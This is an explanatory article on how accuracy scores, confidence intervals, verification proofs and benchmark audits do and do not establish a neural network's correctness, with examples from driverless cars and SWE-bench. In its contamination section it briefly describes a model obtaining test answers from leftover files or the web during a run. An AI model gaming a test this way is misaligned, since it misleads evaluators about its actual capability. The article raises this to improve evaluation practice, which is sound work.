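# Kinds of Evidence for a Neural Network's Correctness and What Each Establishes

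## What it means for a neural network to be correct

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. People use networks to read medical scans, transcribe speech, help steer cars, and write text and software, so they need to know whether the outputs are right. To find out, engineers score the network on new examples, check the data for flaws, search for inputs that make it fail, delete parts of it, or try to explain its internal arithmetic. These methods give evidence for different claims. Because the word "correct" covers all of those claims, it is easy to take strong evidence for one as evidence for another.

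### A function with fixed constants

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a network as a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of weights $A$, adds a list of constants $b$, and applies a simple function $f$, giving $f(Ax + b)$. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the stack computes a single function, written $N$ below.

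Training is the procedure that chooses the weights. An engineer supplies examples, each an input paired with the desired output (its label), and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels. The course slides *Model Correctness and Accuracy* explain that, to a software engineer, the weights are constants in the learned function once training ends. The same input therefore always gives the same output. Systems that write text usually add a random choice after the network computes its output, but the network itself is still a fixed function.

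Bollig gives two networks small enough to check by hand. Both take two numbers and return one, and they share the same layout. In one of them every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and the output works out to $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$, which is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The other has less tidy weights:

$$N(x_1, x_2) = 0.07 + 0.24\,h_1 + 0.84\,h_2 + 0.97\,h_3$$

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2)$$

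The network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These three results are consistent with a slightly inaccurate maximum function. Whether the network is one depends on what it means for a network to implement a function. The same difficulty arises with networks that have billions of weights, where nobody can do the algebra.

### The missing specification

The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* puts one question first: "Correct with regard to what?" Ordinary programming usually has an answer. The book's example is a function that takes a date and returns the next one. Its designers can write down that it should return the following day in the Gregorian calendar and report an error if the input is not a valid date. This is a specification, a statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, against which someone judges a program or a model.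 Under this specification, a single wrong date is a bug, so nobody would accept a function that gets only 99 per cent of dates right.

Suppose a network receives a radiology image and reports whether the patient has cancer. Its developers have a goal, some medical knowledge and a collection of images with known diagnoses, but no rule that determines the right output for an arbitrary image. Bollig similarly notes that it is extremely hard to state mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a network. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the difficulty formally. A full specification would consist of the set of inputs that can really occur and the true answer for each. In general, nobody can compute or write down either part, and the network is built to approximate the true answers.

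*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats labelled examples as a second, "inductive" half of the requirements, which covers what the written half cannot. Examples are a weak substitute because they fix the right output only at a finite number of points. Even formal verification, which aims at mathematical proof, tends to rely on them. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls the usual practice "data as specification". The engineer takes a labelled image and requires the network to give the same label to everything very close to it. On a standard set of handwritten digits, such neighbourhoods around the training images covered none of the test images, so a proof about all of the neighbourhoods would not have applied to any test image.

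People can often specify part of what a neural network should do even when they cannot specify the whole task. *Machine Learning in Production* understates this when it concludes that engineers should stop calling models correct or buggy and ask whether a model fits its purpose, though that is sensible advice for the task as a whole. An engineer who cannot define "creditworthy" can still require that two applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. Bollig lists this kind of fairness among several requirements that logic can express exactly. Another is that a small replacement network pick the same class as the large one it replaces. Sometimes the standard comes from an older program. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) uses conventional algorithms for choosing video quality and controlling internet congestion to derive specifications for networks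 that now do those jobs.

Meeting a specification also doesn't show that the specification was the right one. For example, a flawless Gregorian date function is no use to a customer who wanted the Hebrew calendar.

### Four claims that share one word

Given a complete or partial specification, let $S(x, y)$ mean that $y$ is an acceptable output for input $x$. The sentence "the network is correct" can mean at least four different things.

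One is that the network is right on average. This needs a test distribution $D$, meaning the source from which test inputs come, with the frequency of each kind of input. Let the score $s(x, y)$ be 1 when $S(x, y)$ holds and 0 when it does not. The claim is then that the expected score is high enough:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,s(x, N(x))\,\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \delta$$

The left side is the probability that the network gives an acceptable output on a random draw from $D$, and $\delta$ is the error rate the engineer will tolerate. This probability weights inputs by how common they are under $D$, so errors on rare inputs barely lower it, however much damage they might do.

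A much stronger claim is that the network is right on every input in some set $X$:

$$\forall x \in X:\quad S(x, N(x))$$

This means that for every $x$ in $X$, the output of $N$ on $x$ is acceptable. The statement does not depend on how often each input occurs, so one bad input makes it false, even if that input would occur only once in a century.

Bollig's untidy network shows that a network can have a high expected score even when the "for all" claim is false. Suppose the specification requires the output to be within 0.1 of the larger input, and $D$ draws both inputs uniformly between 0 and 10. The expected score, calculated from the weights, is about 0.96. The "for all" claim over the same range is false because the network returns 10.85 for (10, 0).

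A further claim is that the network will still be right after distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and those it receives in use. The engineer has evidence about $D$ but wants the expected score under some other distribution $D'$. *Machine Learning in Production* gives the example of a self-checkout camera that recognises cucumbers reliably until a local farmer brings in an heirloom variety with a different shape. The book distinguishes this from cases where the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes, as when a fad diet raises winter cucumber sales and last year's forecast for January no longer holds. When the input pairs are drawn from −10 to 0 instead, Bollig's network meets the specification on fewer than one in a hundred. For (−5, −3) it returns 0.07, which is the lowest output it can produce for any input.

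The remaining claim is that the network produces correct outputs by the intended method. This claim has no standard formula, because someone first has to describe that method. Engineers care about the method partly because it lets them predict behaviour on untried inputs. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of techniques for interpreting networks, that good performance on a test set does not imply that the network has learned an adequate solution, and that test sets typically miss part of what a network encounters in deployment.

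### What counterexamples and samples can prove

A "for all" claim is hard to prove, but a single counterexample, an input in $X$ with an unacceptable output, refutes it. The verification tools that *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes therefore search for a counterexample. If the tool finds one, the claim is false, and if it shows that none can exist, the claim is proved.

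The common case falls between those outcomes. Somebody searches for a while, finds nothing and stops, which proves nothing about the whole set. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's classic statement of the point is that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would take more than 10,000 years. A network that reads small greyscale pictures, 28 pixels by 28 with 256 shades, has about $10^{1888}$ possible inputs. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, however, that trying every input is a proof when the set of inputs is finite and small enough.

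For larger sets, Dijkstra thought the only option was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and use its structure. Bollig's untidy network is small enough to illustrate this. When both inputs lie between 1 and 10, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always positive, and $h_3$ is positive only if $x_1$ is the larger input. The network therefore reduces to two formulas: $0.07 + 0.9943x_1 - 0.0019x_2$ when $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, and $0.07 - 0.0048x_1 + 0.9972x_2$ when it is smaller. In both cases, the output differs from the larger input by less than 0.07 throughout that range. So the "for all" claim that failed between 0 and 10 is true between 1 and 10. Sampling could not have proved this, because the range contains infinitely many pairs. Such a proof also remains valid under some distribution shifts, since it holds for any mixture of inputs within the set.

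A single wrong diagnosis does not refute a claim about an average, such as "right on 95 per cent of patients". A random sample can support such a claim, but only for the population it was drawn from. The sample can also mislead by chance. Someone who tried Bollig's network on 20 random pairs between 0 and 10 would see no errors almost half the time. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because it has to allow for which questions happened to be in the test. Neither measures performance on questions from a different population.

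A network's correct answers can't confirm that it reached them for the intended reason, because other methods could give the same answers. But an error that the intended method could never produce shows that the network is using some other method.

### Right on every test item, by the wrong method

Suppose the task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and the program is this:

```
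if the shape is in the top-right or bottom-left corner:
    return "star"
return "moon"
```

Suppose also that in every picture collected so far, the stars happen to be in those two corners and the moons in the other two. The rule gets every test item right, and its expected score under the test distribution is 1. The "for all" claim also holds if $X$ is the set of pictures with that placement. But the rule ignores shape, which the task was to identify, so it is right only half the time if the shapes are equally likely to appear in any corner, and always wrong if the corners are swapped. *Model Correctness and Accuracy* reproduces a toy experiment in which a small network learned this same strategy.

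A program can also use the intended method even though the "for all" claim about it is false. For example, a program might compare outlines and work in every corner but get a few smudged pictures wrong. The corner rule would score better on a test set that includes smudged pictures. A test score may even fail to distinguish the two methods, a problem that researchers call underspecification. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a companion set of slides, gives this problem as a reason for testing in other ways.

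### Five kinds of evidence

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers a network gives on labelled examples not used in its training. Analysts of dataset bias look for features of the data that would let a model reach the right label without doing the task. In an adversarial attack, a tester searches for a small change to an input that turns a right answer into a wrong one. For some networks, a proof called a certificate can rule out every such change up to a stated size. In pruning, engineers remove weights from a trained network and measure how much of its accuracy remains. Interpretability researchers try to explain the computation itself, often by picking out a circuit, a part of the network that they claim carries out a particular behaviour.

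## Accuracy on held-out data

A network's score on its training examples is weak evidence of how it will perform on new inputs, because training adjusts the weights to fit those examples. A program that stored every training input with its label and looked up the answers would score 100 per cent on them and be useless for anything else. Engineers therefore divide their labelled examples before training. They fit the weights on one part, the training set, and measure held-out accuracy on another, the test set.

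Most projects also set aside a validation set, since engineers usually train many versions of a network and keep the best one. Choosing that version by its test score would inflate the score. Suppose 100 networks all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and make their mistakes independently. On a test of 500 items, the highest-scoring network will typically get about 84 or 85 per cent, although it is no better than the others. If the engineers choose with the validation set and use the test set only once, at the end, their choice does not inflate the final score.

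Some evaluators never release the test items. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, in which NIST scores models on datasets that the models' developers cannot see. This guards against contamination, where test items or their answers appear in the training data.

### From a sample to an average

Write $p$ for the network's true accuracy, meaning its expected score under the test distribution $D$. An engineer draws $n$ fresh examples independently from $D$ and gives each output a score $s_i$ of 1 or 0, as before. Each score has expectation $p$, so their average does too:

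$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = p$$

This holds for any network, whatever happens inside it, as long as the examples did not influence the weights or the choice of network. If they did, the scores would tend to be higher than $p$.

The average still varies from one sample to the next. A score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$. Variances of independent scores add up, and dividing the total by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is therefore

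$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice the engineer uses the observed accuracy for $p$. With 500 items and an observed accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500} \approx 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points. Averages of many independent scores closely follow a bell curve, and 95 per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The margin is therefore about 3.5 points either way, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of 76.5 to 83.5 per cent. If the engineer repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

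The formula assumes that the items are a random sample from some population. For a benchmark written by a team of people, it is not obvious what that population is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. This meets the formula's assumption, but the population is hypothetical. It may best be described as all the questions the same team would have written, which might not resemble what real users ask.

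### Models that answer differently each time

Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller separates this from the luck of which questions are in the test. Let $x_i$ be the model's average score on question $i$ over many attempts, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its score from one attempt to another. Then

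$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Asking each question $K$ times and averaging the scores divides the second term by $K$ but leaves the first unchanged. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Two attempts per question then cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

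The balance between the two terms differs from task to task. NIST compared two sets of problems on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83 per cent, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid logical arguments. On the table questions, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts, but their performance varied more between questions. Extra attempts at each question would therefore reduce the uncertainty more on the logic test, while extra questions would reduce it more on the table test.

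### Questions that come in groups

Many tests break the assumption of independence. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several questions about it. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. If a model got each problem either right in all ten languages or wrong in all ten, its 2,500 answers would contain no more information than 250.

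Miller's correction comes from the social sciences. Within each group, or cluster, $c$, the evaluator adds up how far the scores lie above or below the overall average $\hat{p}$, and then squares the total for that cluster:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\hat{p})\Big)^{2}}$$

When the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. The deviations partly cancel if the scores are unrelated, and the result is then close to the ordinary standard error.

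Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, by 1.88 on MGSM and by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Since precision improves with the square root of the number of items, a factor of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The same problem arises outside language tasks, for example when a medical test set contains several scans from each patient.

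### Comparing two networks

Suppose network A gets 400 of 500 items right and network B gets 385, a lead of 3 percentage points for A. If the engineer treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, about 2.6 points. The 95 per cent interval for the lead then runs from about −2 to +8 points. Because this interval includes zero, the result doesn't establish that A is better.

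But both networks answered the same items, and items that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from the per-item differences in score. If A alone was right on 25 items and B alone on 10, the other 465 items, where both were right or both were wrong, each contribute a difference of zero. The standard error of the difference falls to about 1.2 points, and the interval becomes 0.7 to 5.3, entirely above zero. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong answers, treats the 35 disagreements as coin tosses. If neither network were better, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would happen less than 2 per cent of the time.

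Miller also gives a formula for calculating how many questions a test needs. Under fairly typical assumptions, an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, with a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

These methods are decades old, but Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes reporting a single accuracy figure per model, without an error bar, as still the dominant practice. The paper introduces software for calculating the missing intervals and applies it to a published table of MMLU scores for nine language models from 2024 and earlier. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, enough that some gaps will look convincing by chance. After correcting for this, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours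 in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant.

That result is less serious than it may sound, because each of the three gaps would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold if it were the only comparison. Chandrahas also had only the total scores and could not pair the answers question by question, so a paired analysis might show that more of the gaps are real. Smaller tests have a bigger problem, since even a gap of several points can be noise on 500 questions. Reporting standards have started to cover this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for evaluation reports, includes a question about how evaluators accounted for uncertainty in their comparisons.

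### When a test finds no failures

The standard error formula is unreliable when measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%, so these cases need a different calculation. If a network gets all 500 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the engineer had proved that the network never fails.

Let $f$ be the true failure rate. The probability of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. The engineer looks for the largest $f$ that would still give a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time:

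$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $f$, $\ln(1-f)$ is very close to $-f$, so

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a network completes $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. A perfect score on 500 items therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.6 per cent at the same confidence.

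Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in a million. Setting $3/n$ equal to $1/1{,}000{,}000$ means the network must pass three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the required number of trials to about 4.7 million. If the engineers change the network in response to the failure, then strictly speaking the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different network.

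### How many miles show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. They calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the answer is $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

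That is the easiest case, because it assumes no fatal crashes. Real fleets will have some, and a regulator may want to know that the cars are better than human drivers, which takes much longer to establish. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so establishing an injury rate takes less driving.

| What the miles should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
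| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The distances in the last row give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

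Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has covered almost the distance in the first row. It counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo acknowledges that this is not enough to compare fatalities, since cars exactly as dangerous as the average American driver would be expected to produce only about three deaths over that distance. The 275 million figure also applies only to a run with no deaths by a system that stays the same throughout, and Waymo's total pools many versions of its software.

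The evidence is much stronger for injuries. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. They were in about 180 such crashes; at the human rate, there would have been more than 1,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation. A better reason for doubt is that the two rates may not measure the same thing. The human figure comes from police reports, and Waymo's analysts raised it because the police never hear of an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

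The company has an interest in the result, but an outside study also found fewer crashes than with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

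In November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Similar incidents had occurred in May and continued despite an earlier restriction and attempts to fix the fault. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the incidents an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

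Nobody could have predicted this from the 82 per cent figure. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to analyse them separately. It also counts only crashes that injure someone, so it excludes a car that drives into a work zone and hits nobody. Even a broader measure would have averaged a handful of such errors over millions of uneventful miles. The ban is consistent with the injury figure, because a fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still handle one situation dangerously.

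### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose a hospital tests a network on 1,000 scans, 950 from its main scanner and 50 from a portable one that staff use for patients too ill to move.

| Scanner | Scans | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 950 | 941 | 99.1% |
| Portable | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |
| Both | 1,000 | 961 | 96.1% |

The network's overall accuracy is 96.1 per cent, plus or minus 1.2 points. That margin is correct, and more scans in the same proportions would narrow it further, but the network is wrong about most of the patients who are too ill to move.

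This can happen because overall accuracy is a weighted average. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the inputs and the network's accuracy on it is $a_g$, then

$$p = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

If the overall error rate is $e$, the error rate in a group with share $w$ can be as high as $e/w$. Here that limit is 3.9/5, or 78 per cent. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of scans. If the portable scanner produced half of them, overall accuracy would drop to about 70 per cent, with no change in the network or in its accuracy on either scanner.

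In the IIHS study, for example, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent below in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that the driverless cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures put injury crashes there 84 per cent below the human rate. The two results are compatible because the institute counted all police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, while Waymo counted injury crashes through June 2026. Waymo's results also vary by type of crash. Its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury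 crashes.

The remedy is to report accuracy for each group that matters, which requires enough examples of each. With 50 portable scans, the margin on the 40 per cent figure is about 14 points either way, which is narrow enough to reveal a severe weakness but not a moderate one. A group that makes up one input in a thousand will be missing from about 60 per cent of random 500-item tests. Engineers can deliberately collect extra examples of rare groups, then weight each group's accuracy by its true share $w_g$ to calculate the overall figure. But they have to think of the group first, and someone who never recorded which scanner took each image could not have drawn up the table. Checking accuracy by group also matters after pruning, which can harm small groups while barely changing overall accuracy.

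Checking many groups again raises the problem of multiple comparisons. Among 20 groups with identical true accuracy, on average one will fall outside its 95 per cent margin by chance. A bad result in one small group therefore justifies collecting more examples from it before concluding that the network fails there.

### What an engineer may conclude

Suppose the engineer drew the 500 test items independently from the same source that will supply the network's inputs in use, kept them out of training and model selection, and has correct labels for them. If the network got 80 per cent of them right, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its accuracy on further inputs from that source is between 76.5 and 83.5 per cent. That is roughly 1,650 to 2,350 errors over the next 10,000 inputs. A company can use this range to decide how many people it needs to check the outputs, or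 whether the network is worth using at all.

The engineer cannot tell from the score which outputs will be wrong. The range also does not apply to inputs from another source, on which two networks with the same score might behave quite differently. But as long as the inputs keep coming from the same source and nobody changes the network, the engineer can draw the conclusion without understanding how the network works. The conclusion is equally sound for a network with ten weights or a trillion, and for one that reaches its answers by a method nobody intended.

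## When an accuracy score measures something else

Developers of large models mostly report scores on benchmarks, which are shared and usually public tests. A reliable accuracy figure needs correct labels, test items kept out of training, and future inputs from the same source as the test items. Benchmarks often lack at least one of these. Readers also tend to conclude from a benchmark score that a model has a broader ability, such as programming or mathematics, which assumes that the test measures the ability it is named for.

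### Wrong answer keys

In programming benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used from August 2024, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own change without seeing the tests. The change must pass tests that the old code fails, without breaking tests that the old code passes.

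OpenAI assembled the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and three engineers reviewed each problem before release. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that the description never mentioned. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide, checking for functions that the description had not asked for. Another 5.1 per cent had assorted faults.

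One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to improve the diagrams that pylint draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer happened to choose and that isn't in the task description. A model could write a working fix under any other name and fail as soon as the tests start. A wide case comes from the mathematics library sympy, where the original programmer fixed three faults at once and the tests cover all three, although the description mentions only one.

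The 59.4 per cent error rate applies to the problems the auditors picked, which a strong model kept failing, and not to the whole benchmark. Faulty tests can cause such failures, so picking problems this way tends to raise the rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of selection on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers have relabelled all 50,000 images in its validation set, the standard test in computer vision, so Guo could count wrong labels in the whole set as well as among the failures. In the whole set, 11.1 per cent of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61 per cent among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers, trained on ImageNet's labels, got wrong.

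Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of images that all 66 classifiers fail, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that all 66 fail. The share of wrong labels among the failures is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi\, c}{f}$$

With $\pi = 0.111$, $f = 0.038$ and $\theta = 0.61$, $c$ is about 0.21. There was therefore roughly a 21 per cent chance that all 66 classifiers would fail on an image with a wrong label, compared with less than 2 per cent for a correctly labelled image. Auditing only these failures would overstate the rate of wrong labels more than fivefold and still miss almost four fifths of the wrong labels.

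If the engineers judged the 82 problems correctly, at least 16.4 per cent of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. This is a lower bound because the audit did not examine 362 of the 500. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so flawed problems could account for most of the remaining failures.

The same selection effect occurs when benchmark builders make a harder test from items that current models fail. ImageNet-Hard, for instance, consists of images that one strong model could not classify correctly in any of 324 crops. About half come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32 per cent of those had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the labels moved the top ten models by at most two places, so the ranking was more reliable than the scores.

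In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 recorded failures of models that operate websites and desktop programs. They judged 15.3 per cent of the verdicts wrong, including one on a task that asked for the battery level of a machine with no battery data. An answer key can also be wrong in the model's favour, but they sampled only failures, so they could not estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

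A later audit of SWE-Bench Pro did look for undeserved passes. OpenAI had recommended this newer benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 per cent, so the top model must have passed some of the broken tasks too. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

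Label errors affect some models' scores more than others. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the source of the relabelling that Guo relied on, found that a third of the ImageNet validation images show objects from several classes and 3.8 per cent show none. Under the new labels, the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91 per cent, so its lead shrank by 5 points. Part of GPT-5.4's gain may come from more lenient scoring, since an answer now counts as correct if it matches any of the objects the annotators listed. The new labels are not definitive either, since they agree with an earlier relabelling about whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of images.

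### Contamination

Another problem with SWE-bench Verified tended to raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model named the parameter and the approximate version of Django that introduced it. This information was in Django's public release notes.

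OpenAI then searched for contamination across the whole benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each problem's identifier, description, tests and original human-written fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get another model to reveal details of the problem, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much new, problem-specific information the replies contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the details in its own questions.

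All three models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced original fixes or exact wording for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

Matches this specific are strong evidence that the problems or their fixes were in the training data. Finding no match would be much weaker evidence that they were absent, because a model can benefit from training on a text without being able to reproduce it. The matches also don't show how many points contamination added to any score. Measuring that would require comparable problems that the models had not been trained on.

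The obvious remedy is to keep the test private, but this deals with only one of the five kinds of contamination that Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish in *Benchmark Contamination*:

| Kind | Example | What prevents or reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data include the test question or its answer | Keeping the questions private |
| Derivative | The training data include the published case report behind a private medical question | Checking where questions come from, or writing questions that combine several sources |
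| Temporal | A question asks for a prediction, but the training data already include the outcome | Asking about outcomes still unknown when the training data end |
| Distributional | A new word problem follows a pattern that is very common in the training data | Comparing scores on original and altered questions |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test, in a leftover file or on the web | Isolating the test and reviewing a log of the run |

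A private test set cannot prevent derivative, temporal or distributional contamination, because these can occur even if the model was never trained on the test questions. The NIST programme that withholds its test items from developers therefore guards against direct contamination, but not necessarily against the other kinds.

Acquired contamination differs in that it is specific to a particular run of the test. A model that solved the problems itself in one run could copy the answers in another if someone had left the project's later history on the test machine. Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to report on acquired contamination with each score, since a benchmark's publishers cannot vouch for how others will run it.

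The categories are easier to define than to apply. Two outside coders used them to record what 29 documents disclosed about their evaluations. The coders' median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the documents addressed all five categories.

### Does the test measure the ability?

A benchmark with a perfect answer key and no contamination may still lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly and have to justify using a questionnaire instead.

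Developers often test language models on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants may not use calculators, so the question-writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a high score on such questions would not predict performance on problems with large numbers. The score might be accurate for AIME questions and still mislead someone who read it as a measure of general mathematical ability.

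Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts coding the articles. Of these, 78.2 per cent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

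These figures describe what the articles contained, and a benchmark may be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. But the user then has to work out which parts of the ability the benchmark's items leave out and which unrelated skills they require. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, and a model that could solve the problem might fail to produce the format.

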